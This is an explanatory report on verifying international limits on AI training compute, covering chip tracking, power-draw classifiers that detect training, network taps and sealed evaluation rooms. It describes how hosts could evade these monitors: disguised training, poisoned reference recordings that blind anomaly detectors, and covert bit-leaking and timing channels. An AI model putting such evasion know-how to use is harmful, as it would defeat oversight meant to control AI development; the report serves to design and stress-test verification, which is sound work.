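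Another recommendation is that governments keep AI data centres away from military equipment and other sensitive assets where possible. This is easy to do for a site that has not been built yet, and it lets inspectors reach the data hall without seeing those assets. However, it does not protect secrets inside the hall, such as intelligence reports being processed there, which are equally sensitive wherever the hall is located.

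### Sites missing from the declaration

A host could cheat by leaving a site off its declaration. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding hidden buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to contain AI chips, but fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. If inspectors follow each new chip from the plant to a declared hall, a secret site can get chips only through theft, smuggling or the stock that existed before the agreement.

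Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each.

Satellites can find the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggest that searching for buildings may work if the concern is sites with more than 50,000 chips. Both thresholds are far above the 1,000 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of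 enforcement to become unworkable as the permitted amount of computing falls.

A host can also hide a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions building underground, placing the data centre inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, and pumping the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put a data centre under water, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such a site would be to detect.

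Inspectors may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious building. Harack and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this right to get into places for reasons unrelated to the agreement. An honest host could limit what such an inspection reveals by first showing only the building's electrical supply and cooling. A warehouse with a 100-kilowatt connection and no generators cannot run 1,000 H100s, which need more than a megawatt, so the inspectors might not have to see what is on the shelves.

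A dishonest host with five days' warning could remove 125 servers from the building. The transformers, heavy cables and cooling pipes would be harder to remove in that time, and the host would at least have to explain a finished but empty machine room. This evidence would be weaker than the traces of uranium that centrifuge inspectors look for, because inspectors could not tell from an empty room whether the missing machines contained AI chips or were ordinary computers.

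## Telling training from other work by electric current

Counting chips does not show whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. In 2026 several researchers tested whether inspectors could tell the difference from the electric current the chips draw. Measuring current does not require opening a server or reading its memory, but it can also reveal some of the host's secrets. The probe might therefore need an information barrier, as warhead measurements do.

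### A dip at every update

A chip that is training a model repeats three steps. In the forward pass, it runs the model on some examples. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change to reduce the errors. It then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a page of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the finished model on it. Inspectors can't use this ratio directly, because a meter does not show how many pages the chip has processed.

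The update is easier to recognise. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), it distinguishes training more than anything else does. Power draw drops briefly but deeply during an update, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving numbers to and from memory, which leaves its arithmetic circuits with little to do.

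### Readings from the chip and from the cable

The easiest way to look for training is to use the readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine kinds of reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Most of the runs were training, and the rest were inference or unrelated work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

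The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. If that rate held for every half-minute of the day, the classifier would flag a chip that did no training about 88 times. The mistakes probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Inspectors could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier on the disguises. The classifier came to detect every disguise used in its retraining, and detection averaged 92.2 per cent on disguises that were left out. The hardest to detect were those designed with full knowledge of the previous version of the classifier, for which detection ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. That is encouraging,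 because a large training run needs many chips, although the experiments used at most eight at once.

All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. Under an agreement, the host's own software would pass them on, and it could invent them or replay an old recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be needed: a tamper-resistant path from the chip's sensors, a digital signature made with a key in the hardware, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Chips do not yet have such protections, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

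An inspector's own probe avoids this problem because the host's software never handles the reading. The host can change what the probe measures only by changing the work itself, which usually slows the work down. But the inspectors need access to the hardware, a way to seal the probe and probably a continuing presence at the site.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested such a probe on a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They clamped a coil around the chip's power cable to pick up the magnetic field of the changing current without cutting the cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at ten million readings a second. Of these, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI recordings covered 17 public language models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

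Their classifier sorted the recordings into the three groups with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. A program that always answered "training" would have scored 55 per cent. The classifier used only the pattern of the current, not its overall strength. It worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the readings, or about 39,000 a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training in four disguises, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in current at each update raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent. They wrote the rule for that disguise, so it still needs to be tested against disguises designed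 by someone else. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, which an inspector could not count on in any given five seconds.

### Is this the declared work?

Both classifiers check whether the work looks like training, so they need examples of training, preferably including every way to disguise it. Kimpson instead tested whether the work looks like what the host has declared. The first approach resembles checking a warhead for certain attributes, and the second resembles comparing it with a template.

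Kimpson also clamped a coil to one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained his software only on recordings of permitted activity: reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The software then scored each later five-second period by how much it differed from this activity, and raised an alarm when three of five successive scores exceeded a threshold.

On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the alarm typically came after three seconds. For 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

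The false-alarm figure is weak evidence because the chip was idle for more than eight of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for only 28 minutes. Kimpson calculates that the true rate while the chip is generating answers could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site, since 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, as they should during a large training run, but Kimpson tested only one chip, with a small model of 168 million weights. He also did not adapt his disguises to the monitor, as a determined government would.

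An alarm from a classifier means that the host may be training a model, whereas one from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update. Inspectors would have to treat the monitor's alarm as a reason to ask questions.

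Inspectors do not have to foresee every disguise, because the host has to declare everything it runs, but this could become a burden for the host. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. In a smaller test, with references made from a few minutes of work on one day, it flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A company that serves many models and often changes them would need to keep making new recordings, and each new declaration would reveal something about its business to the inspectors.

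### How a bad recording blinds the monitor

Kimpson's method needs two recordings of permitted work. The software uses one to learn what permitted work looks like and the other to set the alarm threshold. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the periods in that other recording exceed.

If a host trains a model while the inspectors make the second recording, the training adds high scores to that recording. Once training makes up about 5 per cent of the recording, the threshold rises to a level typical of training, and later training may no longer exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to 340 periods of honest work, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training. Training during the first recording has a similar effect, because the software learns to treat training as permitted work.

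The inspectors get no warning in either case. The monitor stays quiet during permitted work, as a good monitor would, and a higher threshold even reduces false alarms.

An honest mistake can do the same damage. When Kimpson left idle time out of both recordings, the problem was obvious, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. But when he left it out of only the first recording, the idle periods in the second raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and gave no false alarms.

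Inspectors could guard against this by watching the host make the recordings and later asking it to run known training to check that the alarm goes off. That test would have exposed the monitor blinded by idle time, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. It would have missed the problem with the monitor blinded by the 18 added periods, which still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training but not the disguised kind. To find such a fault, the test has to include training disguised in a similar way, so inspectors must still try to foresee how a host might disguise it.

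Inspectors also need another way to make sure the host is not training during the recordings. A classifier might help, but one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers flagged all of Kimpson's permitted prompt-reading as training.

### One meter for a whole site

Inspectors would need 100,000 clamps to measure each chip separately at a site with 100,000 chips. A single meter on the site's supply would be far cheaper and would sit well away from the chips. But the size of the load is weak evidence of AI work, because many ordinary data centres use as much power as an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts.

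A regular pulse in the power draw would be more informative. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange their adjustments, and all wait for the slowest. The power draw drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange and rises with the next step, roughly once a second. Inference should have no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the servers keep changing which requests they process together.

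In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pulse in simulated power readings. The pulse's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Their software tracks these changes. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples that contained no hidden run.

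The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading can cover a whole cycle of high and low power, so the pulse disappears.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute sample would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a day and set the daily rate at 0.1 per cent. They tried eight kinds of disguise. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but the meter still detected 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In a test on a very small model, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent.

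The slowdown from disguising a run would deter a company that wanted a cheaper product more than a government that wanted a forbidden model. At the pace assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could finish a disguised run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days instead of three. The other 13 per cent of disguised runs went undetected for the whole day, and the test would have missed some of them however long the inspectors watched.

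Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. They based their simulated training on published figures, but devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. Some inference is also regular enough to resemble training, for example when servers process a large batch of documents overnight. If an agreement permitted small training runs at a site, the meter would also detect those, and inspectors could not easily tell from the pulse whether a run exceeded the permitted size.

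Some sites may also use batteries or other storage to smooth the load and protect the electricity grid, and this could remove the pulse from the site's supply. Inspectors could put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too, which brings it closer to the host's secrets.

### How much work an energy reading can hide

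Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors must estimate the amount of computation as well as recognise its type. Counting operations from metered energy is difficult because the energy per operation varies. On the Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed by a factor of about 13 with the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number) and by a factor of almost two with the numbers themselves. Multiplying by zero, for instance, uses less energy because fewer transistors switch.

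Inspectors therefore have to allow for the possibility that the declared work was expensive. A cheating host can run it cheaply and use the remaining energy for something else. Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out. They express it as a share of the operations the chip could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. It is the smaller of these two quantities:

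*h* × (*E* − *e*) / *c* + *b*

(1 − *h*) × *g*

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. *E* and *e* are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might need, and *c* is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might need. *b* allows for uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for anything other than calculation, and *g* is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. The upper expression gives how much hidden work there is enough energy for, and the lower one gives how much there is enough time for.

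On the A100, *E* was 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), *e* was 1.10 and *c* was 0.51, so *b* is about 0.26. The value of *g* is 2 because the chip handles a simpler number format twice as fast. If the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity (*h* = 0.42), the energy expression gives 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the time expression gives 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. At any other value of *h*, one of the two is lower, so 1.16 is the worst case.

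The hidden work that the meter can't rule out is more than the chip could do in the whole period using the declared format. If the hidden work must also use that format, which is more realistic for training a large model, the worst case falls to 0.66.

The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues also compared real runs that used the same total energy, and one contained hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

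Inspectors can lower the bound if they know or assume more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those in the rows above.

| What the inspectors know or assume | Largest hidden computation, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two AI calculations the researchers measured | 0.071 |
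| The chip was never cold and idle, which narrows *b* | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. Nobody can currently provide a trustworthy clock reading, and without one the bound stays at about 1. One reason to accept the condition on the hidden work is that the operations that used the least energy, behind the figure of 1.16, were multiplications by zero, which would be useless to a cheat. But the condition rests on only two measured examples.

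Even a share of 0.059 allows a lot of hidden work at a large site. As a rough illustration, if the same share applied to the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two days, though 10²⁷ would take more than five years. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a bound for a whole site, and they took their energy readings from the chip's own counters. An outside meter would also pick up energy lost in cooling and power conversion, which would loosen the bound.

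Identifying training is easier than measuring how much of it took place, because one distinctive pattern can be enough. The dip in power at each update does not depend on how much energy an operation uses, and a host has to hide it each time, which usually takes extra resources. To estimate the amount of training, inspectors have to convert energy into operations, and the host controls most of what determines the conversion rate. Power readings are therefore better suited to checking a ban on training at a site than a limit on the size of the models trained there.

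### What else the current reveals

Physical traces of computation, known as side channels, can also reveal secrets. Much of the earlier research on them was about theft. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which researchers inferred a neural network's architecture from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables. This is the most relevant precedent for an inspector's clamp, which would take its signal from the same place.

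Weights can leak too. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a small two-layer network by measuring radio emissions from the chip running it. Their probe was right at the chip and took 20 billion readings a second. In a more exploratory experiment, they detected revealing signals a metre away from a graphics card running a language model, even through glass. They did not show that anyone could copy a large model from its supply cable, which would be much harder.

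Users' text may also be at risk. Many large language models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) showed that someone who knows only which experts a model used can recover 91.2 per cent of the word fragments in short passages. An inspector would first have to infer the expert selections from the current, and the paper lists side channels as one way they might leak.

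A host would have good reason to object to an inspector taking raw recordings home, even if nobody can decode them yet, because better methods might extract more from them in five years.

### A barrier around the probe

An information barrier for a current probe would be a sealed box, like the meter imagined earlier on the defence ministry's rack. The simplest way to protect the host is to measure less. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that about 39,000 readings a second are nearly as useful for identifying training as ten million. An electronic filter ahead of the recorder could remove the faster detail, and the inspectors could not restore it by changing the software. This should make it much harder to recover the model's weights, but the slower signal might still reveal its architecture. None of these experiments measured how much secret information a filtered recording reveals.

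The box would also have to delete each recording after analysing it. But a host facing a false accusation might want the recording as evidence. As a compromise, the host could keep an encrypted copy while the inspectors received a cryptographic commitment to it. In a dispute, the two sides could check the recording against the commitment and run a second agreed test on it inside the box.

Kimpson's method creates a further problem because the box has to store information about the host's permitted work, much as a warhead template has to be kept between inspections. A classifier trained on public models avoids this problem because it contains none of the host's secrets.

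The agreed result should be shown by a single light that does not update too often. If the box produced a result every five seconds, inspectors would receive 17,280 a day and might be able to see when particular jobs started and stopped. One result a day would conceal this. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so inspectors would still learn of a violation, but possibly only after it was over.

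The parties would also need to limit the inspectors' questions. If inspectors could adjust the threshold at will, they could work out the hidden score from a series of red and green lights, just as they could work out the mass of plutonium in a container. Using a new version of the classifier is equivalent to asking a new question. But inspectors would need new versions from time to time, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier improved mainly by learning from each new set of disguises. The agreement could allow, say, two updates a year and let the host examine each one before inspectors use it.

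Letting the host examine the software is the hardest part, because a host that knows the test can prepare for it. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, disguises designed with this knowledge escaped the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. Warhead inspectors have less of this problem, because a host that knows how a plutonium test works still needs plutonium to pass it. The best protection for a current probe would be to test for something training requires, such as the update itself, so that the test is hard to evade even for a host that knows it.

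Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson did not build such a barrier. They had no secrets to protect, and Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings, as did Kimpson. The three hardware protections that Rahman and Tajdari propose come closest, but they would stop a host from faking the readings and would not stop an inspector from learning too much.

A meter on the whole site's supply might be the easiest place to start. At 20 readings a second, it would collect only 6,000 numbers in five minutes, so a very simple computer that both sides could check might be able to do the analysis. The raw readings would still show how busy the site was and how long each training step took, which depends partly on the size of the model and the design of the network. The barrier would therefore still protect some sensitive information, though far less than beside a chip.

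## Network taps and sealed evaluation rooms

A power meter may show that chips are training a model, but not which model they are running or what a customer asked it to do. Those facts would matter under an agreement that allowed only approved models or banned certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes recording everything that enters and leaves the chips. The inspector would hold only fingerprints of this record. Computers in a sealed room on the host's premises would later check a random sample of the original data.

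Cankaya published the paper as a draft to attract corrections. It assumes that both sides are states with the best hackers in the world and the help of all their companies. It also assumes that a cheating host wants to stay in the agreement and therefore must avoid being caught even once. A host that cheats often would then have to escape every check, so inspectors can deter it by checking only a small sample.

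### One request, from the cable to the verdict

When a customer asks a model to translate a letter, the request travels down a network cable to a pod, a group of a few hundred chips whose only outside connections are cables of this kind. A network tap on the cable copies the traffic without interrupting it, divides the copy into blocks and calculates a hash of each block, which serves as a cryptographic commitment to its contents. The tap cannot distinguish the letter from other traffic, because it processes requests, replies, file transfers and engineers' commands as a single stream of bytes.

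The hashed blocks of traffic rarely line up with the requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed design for the taps, includes the example of a tap that hashes 150 packets at a time. If one reply takes 120 packets and the next takes 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 packets of the second. The host therefore keeps an index, or manifest, of which requests belong to which hashes. It also has to store the original traffic or be able to recreate it exactly.

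The hashes leave the site by optical fibre, and the inspector stores them. The host receives a copy of the signal, calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. Each side notes when the hashes arrive. The tap does not report the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.

Some weeks later, the inspector picks hashes at random, including one that covers the letter, and sends the list into the evaluation room. The host feeds in the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details of the run. The room contains one computer that the host trusts and another that the inspector trusts. Cankaya recommends adding a third, trusted by an outside party. The computers all receive the same data and hash it again. If the host cannot produce the traffic, or if the hashes differ, the host fails the challenge.

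Each computer then reassembles the request from the packets and runs the declared model on it. If this produces the same translation, the chips probably did what the host claims, and software then checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the request was a permitted use. A different translation could mean a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate.

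The computers compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room, and the inspector never sees the contents of the traffic. If the verdicts agree that there was no violation, the inspector receives only the list of hashes that passed. If they agree that there was one, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious traffic. If the verdicts differ, none is released and the parties investigate.

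By the same formula as for sampling servers, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of the records are false. But the 200,000-chip site in Cankaya's example handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent would be 17 million false records a day. If a host misused an approved model only a thousand times a day, inspectors would need about 50 million random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those requests. The design is therefore much better at detecting a large hidden operation than a few forbidden questions, although Cankaya wants it to detect forbidden uses of approved models too.

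### Glass that both sides can inspect

Warhead inspectors have struggled for decades to find electronics that both sides would trust, and modern chips make this harder. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers built a hidden malicious function into a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. The chip's layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The design therefore lets each side rely on its own computers. Both sides must trust only the simple, mostly optical parts that control where the data can go, and these contain no computing logic.

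The most important of these is the fibre splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or take it to a laboratory and put a spare in its place. The host uses splitters to copy everything the inspector's devices send out. The host does not have to know how those devices work if it can calculate what they should have sent and compare that with the copy.

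The inspector's questions enter the room through a one-way link. The link has only a laser at the inspector's end and only a receiver at the room's end, so data cannot return along the same fibre. The host can also attach splitters to check for light travelling back towards the inspector.

Comparing the digits does not fully protect the host, because the inspector's device could send the right digits and hide a message in the tiny delays between them or in slight changes in the colour of the light. To prevent this, a device belonging to the host turns the signal into electrical pulses and sends it again with a new laser, in batches or at random intervals. This removes the hidden message without changing the digits. The host could use the same device to change an unwelcome verdict, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's computer, which checks that the digits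 are still the same.

Quickly re-running a large model requires AI chips that are too complicated for anyone to confirm are trustworthy. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer sends the chips the request but withholds the answer the host claims to have produced, then compares that answer with the one the chips return. Without the host's answer to copy, even a rigged chip has to do the calculation.

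This arrangement depends on the computers in the room not sharing a weakness. If one carefully prepared input could take over both computers that check the host, the host could get a false verdict out of the room. The computers therefore need to come from different suppliers and use different hardware and software, while still producing identical output.

### A leak of one bit at a time

The inspector's computer handles the host's secrets in readable form, and its makers can program it to leak some of them through deliberate errors. Suppose it gives a wrong verdict whenever a particular bit of the model's weights is 1. That verdict doesn't match the one from the host's computer, so no verdict is released. The inspector outside learns from the missing verdict that the bit is 1. The host sees only that the verdicts didn't match, which could be due to an ordinary bug.

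Cankaya puts this leak at one bit per event and suggests that the parties agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they suspect foul play. Suppose the room issues one verdict a day and the agreement allows 12 faults a year. The inspector sees the dates of the faults, and the computer can control when they occur. There are about 10²² ways to spread up to 12 faults over 365 days, enough to convey about 73 bits, compared with 12 bits if each fault conveyed only one.

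At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take over a hundred billion years, but stealing a 128-bit encryption key would take less than two years. Stealing a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the host has trained a particular military model, could take only a single fault. The host would therefore have to keep its keys out of the room and worry most about short secrets.

A lower limit on faults reduces the possible leak but causes more false suspicion. If the equipment in the room fails by accident six times a year on average, it would exceed a limit of 12 in about one year in a hundred. A limit of eight would reduce the possible leak to about 53 bits, but an honest inspector would exceed it in 15 years in a hundred. Issuing fewer verdicts works better. With one verdict a month and at most three faults a year, no more than about eight bits could leak, though a violation might go unreported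 for weeks.

### The gateway and the shared data centre

The sealed room protects the host from the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues deal mainly with the opposite risk, that a host will run forbidden work inside the monitored cluster and smuggle out the results. Their secure gateway sits between a site's outside connection and its internal network. It sends the inspector hashes of the traffic, as the working paper's taps do, but it also changes the traffic that passes through it.

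The gateway overwrites some fields in network packets with random numbers, because the sender can fill in these fields more or less freely and could hide information in them. When a data centre opens a connection, for instance, it may choose from about 28,000 port numbers, and the choice can carry nearly 15 bits of hidden information. The two sides generate the random numbers jointly so that neither can choose them. The gateway also holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

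Faked breakdowns are harder to prevent. A site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If the host could choose where in a long reply each failure occurred, it could send out about 1,000 bits a day. It could send out far more through the wording of the replies. If the re-run does not reproduce each reply exactly, and the inspector has to accept small differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host can hide about 0.1 bits in every token (a word or part of a word). At full capacity, that would be 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a terabyte of weights in under three days.

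The gateway paper leaves the re-running and judging to a separate facility, which the working paper designs. The two papers also tend to place the boundary differently. A single gateway layer could surround the whole data centre, whereas Cankaya would put taps around each pod where chips serve customers. The fastest traffic runs between chips working on the same reply, and small pods keep that traffic inside the pod, where it does not cross the taps. Training does not fit into such small pods, so either the boundary would have to enclose the whole training cluster or the taps would have to sample the much faster links inside it.

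Harack and colleagues had earlier proposed digital perimeters, which also commit to a cluster's traffic, and a mutually verified data centre for checking sensitive work. A shared data centre would be simpler to operate than three rival computers that check each other, but it brings back the difficulty of authenticating and certifying one machine for two owners. Cankaya's room avoids that difficulty, but it needs more equipment and produces a fault whenever the computers disagree.

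### Parts on the shelf, and a first wipe

Nobody appears to have built the complete system, but many of its parts are in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have turned a network switch into a device that scrubs hidden messages from packets at 100 billion bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software at about 39 million bits a second, and say it still needs testing in hardware. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, with one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results.

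According to Cankaya, the engineering firm Amodo Design has compared different kinds of network tap and is investigating whether simple splitters still work at the speeds of the fastest links in a data centre. A splitter divides the light between two fibres, so each receiver gets a weaker signal. In June 2026 Amodo also published a note on algorithms for verifying inference and training by checking the work afterwards.

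Amodo has also begun experimenting with wiping a machine's memory to show that it holds no hidden model or stored results. The inspector fills all the memory with random data, which cannot be compressed, and then requests randomly chosen pieces. A machine that had kept something else would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, and the delay could reveal this. Reading local memory takes about 100 billionths of a second, while a request to another server takes at least ten times as long. Cankaya expects wiping a pod's working memory to take tens of minutes, and wiping its storage drives to take hours. He describes Amodo's experiments as early work, and says that to his knowledge nobody has yet shown that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's.

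Two alternatives would put less foreign equipment in the building. In chip attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report of what it is running. The inspector then has to trust the chip's maker to resist every government, including its own, and Cankaya doubts that a rival state would have that trust. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, in which the host's own chips compute evidence that a particular model produced a given reply. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical, since no inspector's computer would then have to handle the host's data. They still require far more computation than ordinary inference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic's prototype has a per-chip overhead of about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That rules out proving every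 reply, but proving a sample may be feasible. One H100 processes about 110 tokens a second, so in a day it could prove about 9,000 requests of 1,024 tokens. If all the proofs were valid, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that the wrong model handled less than about 0.03 per cent of requests. However, the developers do not promise that their paper, their formally proved protocol and the working code all match, and a proof of which model replied does not show whether the use was permitted.

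### Sums that come out differently

The evaluation room is of little use if a faithful re-run gives a different answer from the original. AI chips round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four digits of precision, for example, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. A model adds many numbers for every token, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which token it produces.

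Cankaya argues that the host can make its results reproducible by recording five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, software in the room can add the numbers in the original order, even on a different kind of computer. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a small language model of about four billion weights, using software not yet built for speed. The demonstration supports the principle, but a company may serve many models that are much larger and update its software every week.

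Commenting on the paper's forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader said exact replay demanded much more than the draft implied, because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break it and any update might too. The reader expected this burden to push serious work, honest or not, onto chips outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese company, had made the inference code for its V4 model fully reproducible.

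The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones, so spot checks are harder. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem, and suggests starting with inference and examining finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That leaves a large gap in an agreement whose main rule is a limit on training runs. The taps could still help enforce such a limit indirectly, because if verified inference accounts for every chip's time at a site, little capacity is left for training.

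### Faults that look like cheating

A hash mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If inspectors made 3,200 checks a day at each of 100 sites, and one honest re-run in a million produced a mismatch, they would have about 117 unexplained mismatches a year. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated each one as a violation, but if they got used to dismissing them, a cheat could pass off a real violation as another malfunction.

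Running the same record again on a different machine would resolve many of these cases, because a random error is unlikely to recur. But each repeat also gives the inspector's computer another chance to leak a bit. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for its typical errors first, and then agree on investigative steps that reliably establish whether the cause was malice or accident. He does not say what those steps should be.

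The last stage, judging what a model was used for, will probably produce more false alarms than the re-runs, because whether a reply helped with fraud is often a matter of opinion, while whether a model is on the approved list has a definite answer. Cankaya would give the task partly to AI systems. If these wrongly flagged one honest request in a thousand, 3,200 checks a day at each site would produce about three false alarms. The same forum reader argued that a cheat need not evade the sampling. It could stay within the usual number of false alarms and rely on inspectors learning from them to ignore anomalies.

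That seems the most serious objection to using the design to police forbidden uses, and better guards or cables would not resolve it. The objection is weaker for a rule that allows only listed models, because the computers in the room can check mechanically whether a model is listed. Stored records also help a little, since inspectors can re-examine them with better software, but a finding made years after the event may come too late to be useful.

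### Guards, drives and a new way in

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. No one has yet shown that the whole system would meet either target. The most detailed estimate is for storage. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips might have to keep 1,260 million gigabytes of replies a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. The chips would cost roughly $3 billion, so the drives could use up most of the 1 per cent. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes about 200 bytes of packaging around every token, and better data handling could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. The estimate excludes the guards, the evaluation room and the chips that re-run the work.

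Guards are essential because a tap records only the traffic on its cable. A host could send results out by radio, through the power lines or on a drive in someone's pocket. Cankaya proposes that inspectors continuously monitor who enters the site and which devices they touch, and install sensors that raise an alarm at suspicious radio signals or sounds. In the main halls, he would accept hidden channels that carry less than about a thousand bits a second, because blocking them entirely is much harder.

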